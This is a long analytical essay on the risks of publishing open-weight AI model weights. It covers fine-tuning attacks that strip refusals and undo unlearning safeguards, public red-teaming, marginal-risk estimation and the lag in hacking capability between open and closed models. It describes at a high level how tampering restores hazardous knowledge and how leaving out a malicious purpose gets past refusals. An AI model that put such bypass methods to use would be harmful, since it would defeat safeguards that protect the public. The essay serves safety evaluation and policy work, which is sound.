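Wallace and colleagues report that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. Much of the improvement therefore came from knowledge the model already had but was trained not to share. On the professional hacking challenges, where the published model didn't refuse, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

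The gap was also zero on the simulated networks without hints, but this result is less informative because every model failed every exercise. A modification could have made the model considerably better at hacking without changing its score, so a small gap is reassuring only on a test that some models can partly pass.

A large gap doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. A model that writes better answers than experts in a test may still be unable to help a novice produce a weapon. The modified gpt-oss, for example, was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory work, which a novice would need help with.

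### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models) and Daniel Kang (who researches how well AI agents can hack) to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the data and tests, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent.

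Some of these changed the experiment itself. OpenAI added training data on finding faults in laboratory protocols, created a new test from protocols that weren't online, and tried a stronger way of running the hacking model. It also separated failures caused by refusals from other failures and explained how it calculated the expert scores.

OpenAI's model card gives reasons for rejecting the other three urgent recommendations:

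- The reviewers wanted OpenAI to use best-of-N sampling, which generates several attempts and keeps the best, in all its tests. OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little further improvement.
- They wanted ProtocolQA dropped from the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that it gave a safety signal no other test provided.
- They wanted an estimate of what someone could do by using closed models and turning to an open one whenever the closed models refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its tests, most of which use harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous ones, so the result would say little about real malicious tasks.

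OpenAI's decision to keep ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment is somewhat suspect, since the modified model did worse than experts on it. But the model also did worse than experts on the new test of unpublished protocols, so dropping ProtocolQA would probably not have changed the conclusion. The third refusal is harder to accept, because a person planning an attack could well combine models in this way. If harmless questions can't reveal the danger, that is a reason to look for better ones. OpenAI doesn't explain why it rejected the eight less urgent recommendations.

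### The public red-teaming challenge

A public challenge, such as OpenAI's $500,000 challenge for gpt-oss, is good at finding problems that nobody had thought to test for. Hundreds of people with different languages and professions will try things that a small team wouldn't. Because everyone has the same weights, the judges can check whether a reported failure is real.

A prize contest is much less suited to estimating the worst case. The entire prize fund was smaller than the seven-figure computing budget of a single adversary in OpenAI's study. Few entrants could have afforded to train the model as intensively as OpenAI did, and those without specialist biological data or expertise couldn't have judged whether dangerous answers were correct. A prize for new problems also gives people little reason to measure a known one, such as how cheaply someone can remove the model's refusals.

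The challenge began after the weights were public, so its findings couldn't affect the release, though they could help OpenAI with its next model and warn businesses that use gpt-oss. If the entrants found nothing serious in some area, this would be weak evidence that the area was safe, since nobody had to search it thoroughly.

### Tampering as a test of other safeguards

OpenAI's study covers one model. Che and colleagues used tampering attacks to compare many safeguards, and asked whether tampering could also reveal a model's weaknesses to ordinary jailbreaks.

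They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is further training intended to remove particular knowledge. They saved each method's model at eight points in its training and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then attacked each model in 11 ways, five that changed only the input and six that changed the weights or activations. To measure the results, they used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test related knowledge. Guessing should get about 25% right.

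The table has results for the original model and four of the unlearning methods. The last column gives scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model answers open-ended questions.

| Model | WMDP biology before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 78% |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 76% |
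| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 76% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 68% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 12% |

Changing the model's weights largely undid representation rerouting, a safeguard that had held up well against input attacks. With the safeguard in place, the model seemed to know almost nothing about the subject, and the best input attack raised its score by only 2 points. Tampering with the weights raised the score by 40 points, nearly to its level before the safeguard was applied.

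The researchers combined the loss of unwanted knowledge and the damage to useful abilities in a single score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP score − fall in general usefulness) / (original WMDP score − score from guessing)

Usefulness is a weighted average of three general tests, with MT-Bench counting for half. The overall score is scaled so that a perfect method gets 1 and the original model gets 0. Representation rerouting lowered the WMDP score by 0.44 and usefulness by about 0.01, so its overall score is (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96. TAR, the only method that largely withstood fine-tuning, scored 0.09 because the model could no longer write fluently, which would leave people little reason to download it.

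Fine-tuning undid the other methods within 16 training steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. For six of the eight methods, one step raised the score by more than 25 points. A model could hardly learn that much biology from so little training, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

Tampering also gave a cautious estimate of how vulnerable a model was to jailbreaks. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning restored at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an attack that it kept secret from the researchers working on the defences, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A company could therefore tamper with a closed model privately to estimate how vulnerable it might be to future jailbreaks, even though its customers can't tamper with it.

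All 65 models were made from the same model with 8 billion weights, so they are much less varied than one might expect from 65 models. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine existing versions of that model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than the input attacks, but nine models were too few to show whether those that resisted tampering better also resisted jailbreaks better.

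### How the gap changes with model size

Larger models usually contain more knowledge, so removing their safeguards should expose more of it. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Their definition of the safety gap is narrower than the one above because it includes only what removing the safeguards exposes, not what further training could then add.

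Ideally they would have asked dangerous questions and had experts mark the answers. They knew of no such set of questions, and publishing one would itself be risky. Instead they multiplied two separate measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on harmless proxy questions × share of dangerous requests answered

Accuracy on WMDP biology rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the published models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but with their safeguards removed, they complied with up to 95%. Multiplying accuracy by a compliance rate of 95% would give the smallest model a score of 0.52 and the largest 0.81. Most of the models scored below 0.05 as published.

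The scores of the published Llama models stayed roughly flat as the models grew, because the larger ones contained more knowledge but also refused more reliably. A developer who tested only the published versions would have seen no increase in risk with size, even though the danger after tampering kept rising.

The trend is more informative than the absolute numbers. A model that guessed every answer and never refused would score about 0.25 despite being useless. The formula also assumes that a model that can answer harmless questions will be equally good at dangerous ones, which the researchers acknowledge may overstate the risk. They studied only two families of models, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

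Removing safeguards sometimes damaged the model. After fine-tuning, the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically scored 10 to 30 points lower, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Editing the weights directly, without further training, left answer quality almost unchanged.

### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

An attacker can't recover dangerous knowledge just by removing a model's refusals if the model never learned it. Developers can try to keep a model from learning it by filtering the pretraining data, the huge body of text a model learns from before any fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others, reports that this filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, the method filters the data in several stages and uses less than 1% of the computing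 power needed to train the model, but it also discards many harmless documents. The resulting models knew much less about biological threats and withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, whereas Che's team had undone most unlearning methods in 16 steps.

Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack using thousands of training steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, once the attacker has suitable training data. OpenAI's imagined adversary could spend more than ten thousand times as much. Filtering may therefore keep the safety gap small for a casual attacker but not for a rich one, although nobody knows how hard it would be for either to get the data.

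An attacker may not need to train the model. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. A model connected to a search engine can find such texts itself. It might search badly in a field it knows nothing about, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

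OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To test whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing requests. If the filtering had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology, but the two performed similarly.

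I doubt that this contradicts *Deep Ignorance*.

Training data with half as many biology texts may still contain most of the important facts, because textbooks and papers repeat one another. The two models also differed in other ways that could have hidden a small effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science, and that its success may depend on the details. Model cards often leave out how much data a developer removed, which makes it hard to compare attempts.

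Other safeguards have proved less durable than their developers claimed. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, two defences designed to resist tampering, and found that small changes to the fine-tuning settings could defeat them. A defence can pass its developers' tests by blocking the particular attacks they tried and still fail against others. Che and colleagues later found the same weakness in RepNoise: the WMDP score of a model protected with it rose from 29% to 65% after tampering.

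Casper and colleagues report that inventors often claim their defences resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have found that the best defences hold for only several hundred training steps. These figures use different units, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. A single step can use many examples. Che's single-step attack used 64, and at that rate 300 steps would use 19,200. Claims about durability mean little unless they specify the kind of attack, the data, the computing power and the number of steps.

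### Can anyone test enough modifications?

A fair criticism of worst-case evaluation is that nobody will ever test every modification. Besides fine-tuning a model, people can merge it with another, remove some of its weights, compress it or use its answers to train a new model. Each method has many settings, and a safeguard that survives one method may fail against another. Casper and colleagues say that testing them all would take an impractical amount of computing power. A developer could also choose weak attacks, report a small gap and claim to have tested the worst case.

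*TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests for how tampering affects a model's safety and general abilities. Its own experiments report one measure of harmfulness, StrongREJECT, partly because it tends to rise and fall with three others. The correlations range from 0.54 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so a model that looks safe on one measure could still look worse on another.

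A stated budget also makes an incomplete test useful. A tester can't prove that nobody could make the model dangerous, but can report that "with a million dollars of computing, these data and this expertise, we raised the score from 0 to just above the experts' level." Others can check that claim and try to beat the score with the same published weights. If another team gets a higher score for less money, the developer's estimate was too low, and the two results show by how much.

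The budget a developer assumes for an attacker has to be realistic, but many attackers won't need to spend that money themselves. One skilled group can spend a million dollars modifying a model and then upload the result for anyone to download. A developer should therefore assume the budget of the richest group likely to share its work, even if it worries most about novices. It should also date its estimate, because computing gets cheaper, specialist datasets spread, and new ways of using a model can improve its performance long after release. A modification that was out of reach during testing may later become affordable, while the same weights are still in circulation.

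## Marginal risk: what a release adds to what people already have

A worst-case evaluation estimates what someone could do with a modified model, but not how much of that they could do without it. A person planning a cyberattack can already search the web, download free hacking tools, use an older open-weight model or try to get around a closed model's safeguards. If a new model gives this person nothing better, publishing it may do little harm even if it scores highly on a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI partly allowed for this when it compared its modified gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models.

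Marginal risk is the harm that the release itself adds:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

A model's marginal risk is the change in expected harm from releasing it, where expected harm is the average of the possible harms weighted by their probabilities. Suppose hospitals would suffer 100 serious cyberattacks next year without a new model and 103 with it. The model's marginal risk is three attacks. If defenders used the model so well that attacks fell to 98, the marginal risk would be negative. Only one of the two scenarios will happen, so any estimate of marginal risk includes a guess about the other.

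### Six steps for estimating it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure, based on the way computer security specialists analyse threats. The co-authors are mostly academics, but they include staff of Meta and Hugging Face. The procedure covers deliberate misuse and takes one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
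2. Describe how much of this harm people already do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence of how much open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One of their worked cases is the use of AI to find flaws in software. The threat comes from lone hackers, small groups and states, who already have tools for the job. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit is a free kit for testing whether someone can break into a system. Defenders have to worry about every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works. They run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and build systems in layers so that a single flaw doesn't let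 an intruder all the way in.

At the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether the tools ran on open models. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, but it would have trouble telling criminals from security staff, who also look for flaws. Language models could also help defenders. Researchers had already used them to extend a popular fuzzing tool, and Google used them to explain what suspicious files do. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low.

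That conclusion depended on three stated assumptions: defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached the opposite conclusion. They judged the marginal risk considerable and the available defences weak. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, but once someone had fine-tuned an open image model to depict a particular person, others could use it without any skill. Many of these models ran on a laptop or phone, and people had already used them to harm real victims.

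### The evidence in 2024 and since

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps. They judged six of the studies incomplete. The ones on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence about the fourth step. These studies hadn't established that open models made matters worse, though their warnings may still be right.

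We now know much more about what open models can do. In June 2026, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a later stage of an attack with ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones.

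CAISI's tests also confirmed that it's hard to separate honest from malicious security work. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that had a plainly malicious purpose, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. It refused none of 10 tasks that involved building an attack but didn't state such a purpose. An attacker could therefore get help by leaving out the reason.

All these tests measure ability. Estimating marginal risk also requires knowing how many attackers use open models, what they would otherwise have used, and how much more damage they do as a result. The fourth step is therefore still incomplete for hacking, though less so than in 2024. The "low" verdict applied to the models of that time, and its third assumption looks much less likely to hold now. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

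### Choosing what to compare a release with

People who agree on the definition of marginal risk can still disagree about the baseline, meaning what attackers would have without the release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of an earlier Columbia Convening, summarises a policy brief that offers both closed models and older technologies, such as web search, as baselines. A third possible baseline is the open-weight models people can already download.

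Early arguments about biological weapons depended on this choice. Kapoor and colleagues describe one group that found open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and another that pointed out that the same information was on the internet. Both could be right, because the first group had measured what a model could provide, while the second was asking what it added to a web search. Two studies from early 2024 found that language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Those results are about the models of the time, and access to information may not be the main obstacle to an attack.

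How much GLM-5.2 adds depends heavily on the baseline. It adds a great deal over a search engine, which can't carry out the steps of an attack, but a more modest amount over the open-weight models already available. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking challenges, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 39.3% and estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

GLM-5.2 could add to what attackers already have, even though it scored only 21.4% on ExploitBench, far below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1%). CAISI tested versions of the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, and criminals don't normally get those versions. The fair comparison is with what an attacker could get out of GPT-5.5 or Claude despite the filters, monitoring and account bans. Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating a closed release as safe in itself, since people can get around its safeguards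 too.

Expected harm without the release depends on the best alternative each attacker could actually use, given its price and safeguards. A novice might have only a web search or a closed model that often refuses, while a state might have a private model and a team of specialists. The same release could therefore add a lot for the novice and almost nothing for the state.

A new model can add risk even if it is weaker than one that already exists. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) compares DeepSeek v4 Pro with an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.1, on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek's model was weaker on its own, but it approached the problems differently, so the two together could do more than GLM-5.1 alone. This is a small test by one practitioner, but it shows why a developer can't dismiss the marginal risk just by pointing to a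 stronger model that anyone can already download.

A comparison with closed models can also justify excluding a risk. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, leave out the risk of people losing control of an AI system because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Leaving it out makes sense for estimating marginal risk, but the overall risk could still be large.

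### When small steps add up

Suppose a rule allows a developer to publish any model that is no more than 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. Ten developers then publish a model each, and each model is exactly 10% more dangerous than the last. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

Every release passes the marginal-risk test, yet the danger grows to about 2.6 times its starting level because each release raises the baseline for the next. A test of marginal risk alone therefore sets no limit on the total danger.

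Something similar has happened with general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows five open-weight models from its data.

| Model | Published | Index score | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
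| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 1.7 |

No step is larger than two points, but together they come to almost six. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for neighbouring models overlap heavily, so a rule that stopped only models clearly more capable than the last might have let all of them through. The index doesn't measure danger, and many of these gains are welcome. But a regulator who compared each model's hacking or biology abilities only with those of the last model would have the same difficulty.

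One response is to measure every release against the same baseline. If the invented rule had capped the total increase at 50% over the starting point, the fifth release would have failed, because five increases of 10% compound to about 61%. But a fixed baseline goes out of date. Nobody can recall the four earlier models, so blocking the fifth does not reduce the risk from them, and defences may have improved in the meantime. A baseline from 2024 would by now block many models that give attackers nothing new.

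The other reply is to keep the moving baseline for individual releases and have someone review the total added risk at regular intervals. A developer can estimate what its own model adds, but it has little reason to count what its competitors' earlier models added. A government institute could do this, and could set a ceiling on the total before models reach it. It would also have to keep reviewing old models, because a comparison made on the day of release can't settle how much harm the weights will cause two years later. Tse and colleagues point out that a model's risk can change with the setting in which people use it, even if its capabilities stay the same.

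### "Someone else will publish it"

Developers can use the moving baseline to excuse a release that hasn't happened yet. If a competitor is about to publish an equally dangerous model, the argument goes, holding back achieves nothing. In its simplest form:

marginal risk ≈ h × T

Here h is the extra harm per month while such a model is available, and T is the number of months before someone else would have published an equivalent. If T is zero, the marginal risk is zero. If T is six, the developer is responsible for six months of harm rather than all the harm the model ever does.

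This reasoning is sound if T is known. Before the release, though, T is only a prediction, and the developer making it usually wants to publish. The prediction is least convincing for the leading model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, so Z.ai couldn't point to an equivalent that people could already download.

For hacking, T turned out to be short. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, a more capable model than GLM-5.2, by 27 July, about six weeks after GLM-5.2's release. This partly supports the argument. But if Z.ai and Moonshot each expected the other to publish, each could use the other's release to justify its own, even though the weights would have stayed private for longer if both had waited. The argument is much weaker when developers can agree to wait, or when a government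 can require them to.

Those six weeks also matter to defenders. A hospital that is still installing updates may be vulnerable to an attack in July and safe from the same attack in September. The time defenders usually have depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

### AISI's measurement of the lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI chose to study GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

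The first part of the study used 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding flaws in websites or breaking encryption. AISI rated 18 as solvable by someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 by an apprentice, 19 by a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight only by an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

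AISI chose these 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so it could compare the results with those of earlier models. It also ran the full suite with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The second part used "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its overall performance was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

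AISI concludes that open-weight models now lag the best closed models by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months its internal tests found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far through the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test must be longer than seven months.

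AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep to a plan for long enough. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so most real companies would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The results cover only hacking, so they don't show how far open-weight models trail in biology.

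The open-weight models were much cheaper to run:

| Cost of | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network run of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

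AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. At those prices, someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run of Claude Opus. Comparing models at equal token counts may therefore understate what a cheap model can do for an attacker on a fixed budget.

Longer runs can let a model handle much longer tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study in which raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, measured by how long they take a person. Extra tokens may help open-weight models less, since GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through AISI's network.

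### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot had released the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published their results on 23 July, before the weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives most of the figures below. The overall score for the US models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

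| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones", complete attacks | Not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and far behind the leading closed models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. Small differences on that benchmark probably don't mean much, since CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 had been three points lower two weeks earlier.

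The single complete attack is more worrying than the average. Before that run, only four publicly released models, all closed, had finished "The Last Ones". The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. An attacker can keep retrying with an unreliable model. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. That 10% is a very rough estimate from one success in ten runs, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

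### Other estimates, and why they differ

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models in general ability rather than hacking. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, it had found an average gap of three months and about seven points.

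The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This is generous to the open-weight model. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grew from four months to six.

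Epoch also thinks its estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Closed companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts that serve them badly.

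More recent figures give little sign that the lag is still shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Another Epoch test, on assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, showed a lag of about seven months in September.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
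|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Length of hacking tasks | About 5.7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
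| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend. The best evidence that the lag in hacking has narrowed is AISI's comparison with its own earlier tests, although AISI hasn't published the 2025 results in detail. In all the estimates, the lag is months rather than years.

Developers' own figures can suggest no lag, depending on the benchmark. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, Axios reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Z.ai placed the model behind both on ExploitBench, and two months later Epoch estimated the lag at six to seven months.

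### Why the lag gives defenders time

If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, its developer can give defenders access while keeping some control over everyone else's use. The lag between closed and open models then gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before people can download a model with the same ability and no enforceable safeguards.

Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in February 2026, of which Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 as high severity. Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks in June, but by then an attacker who used it to find the same flaws could not have exploited them against people who had updated Firefox.

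Mozilla then had early access to Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the change partly to better models and partly to better ways of using them. An organisation without Mozilla's engineers would have gained less from access to the model.

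A fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Mozilla usually keeps detailed reports private for several months to protect people who update late. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, after Mozilla had published the fixes but before it had sent them to users. The attacks worked on six Firefox releases and required only one click from the victim. Months of warning are therefore little use to defenders who deliver fixes slowly, even if they find flaws quickly.

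The warning period ends at different times for different attackers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on powerful data-centre chips, which many attackers would have to rent. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Well-equipped attackers may get a given ability after a few months, and a much larger number of people with home computers may get it some months after that.

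### Why the next jump may be different

AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two closed models behind the April 2026 jumps. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, before those jumps. Researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up, so the lag for the newest closed models is always unknown.

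The available scores suggest that this jump was hard to match. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, while Kimi K3 later reached 32%. On Epoch's hacking index, even GLM-5.3 was apparently six to seven months behind when Z.ai announced it, which would put it level with the models of January or February 2026 and behind those of April.

A possible reason is that some developers train their models on the answers of closed ones, which is called distillation. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and a developer copying its model's answers would collect few examples of them. If so, a closed company's filters would also slow down developers who imitate its models.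 But the accusation is unproven, and distillation isn't the only way to catch up. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, which doesn't require a closed model's answers.

Even a constant lag could become more dangerous. According to figures from Lyptus Research, the length of hacking task that the best models can handle has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trail closed models by about the same time, so they can handle tasks about half as long. If the doubling time fell to four months and the lag stayed the same, closed models would handle tasks about 2.7 times as long as open-weight models could. Defenders with access to closed models would have a larger advantage, but they would also face a larger increase in attackers' abilities over the same number of months.

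## How developers decide whether to publish a model

Even a careful estimate of the risk that a release would add is uncertain, but the developer still has to choose between publishing the weights now, publishing them later and keeping them private. Open-weight releases are "one-directional", as Tse and colleagues put it, so a developer that waits can still publish later, but it can't withdraw the weights once they are public.

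OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, so it could look for misuse of the smaller versions while still withholding the most capable one. Casper and colleagues describe a similar approach for current models, in which developers give people partial access, watch for unexpected uses, and change their safeguards or plans before a full release.

### What waiting is worth

While a developer delays publishing a model, researchers, businesses and defenders go without it, and a competitor may publish first. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on what the developer could learn from it.

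Suppose there is a probability p that a model is dangerous. Publishing a dangerous model does net harm H, publishing a safe one brings a benefit B, and the delay costs c. During the delay the developer runs a test that catches a share d of dangerous models and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, and it publishes only if the test raises no alarm. Compared with publishing at once:

value of waiting = p × d × H − (1 − p) × f × B − c

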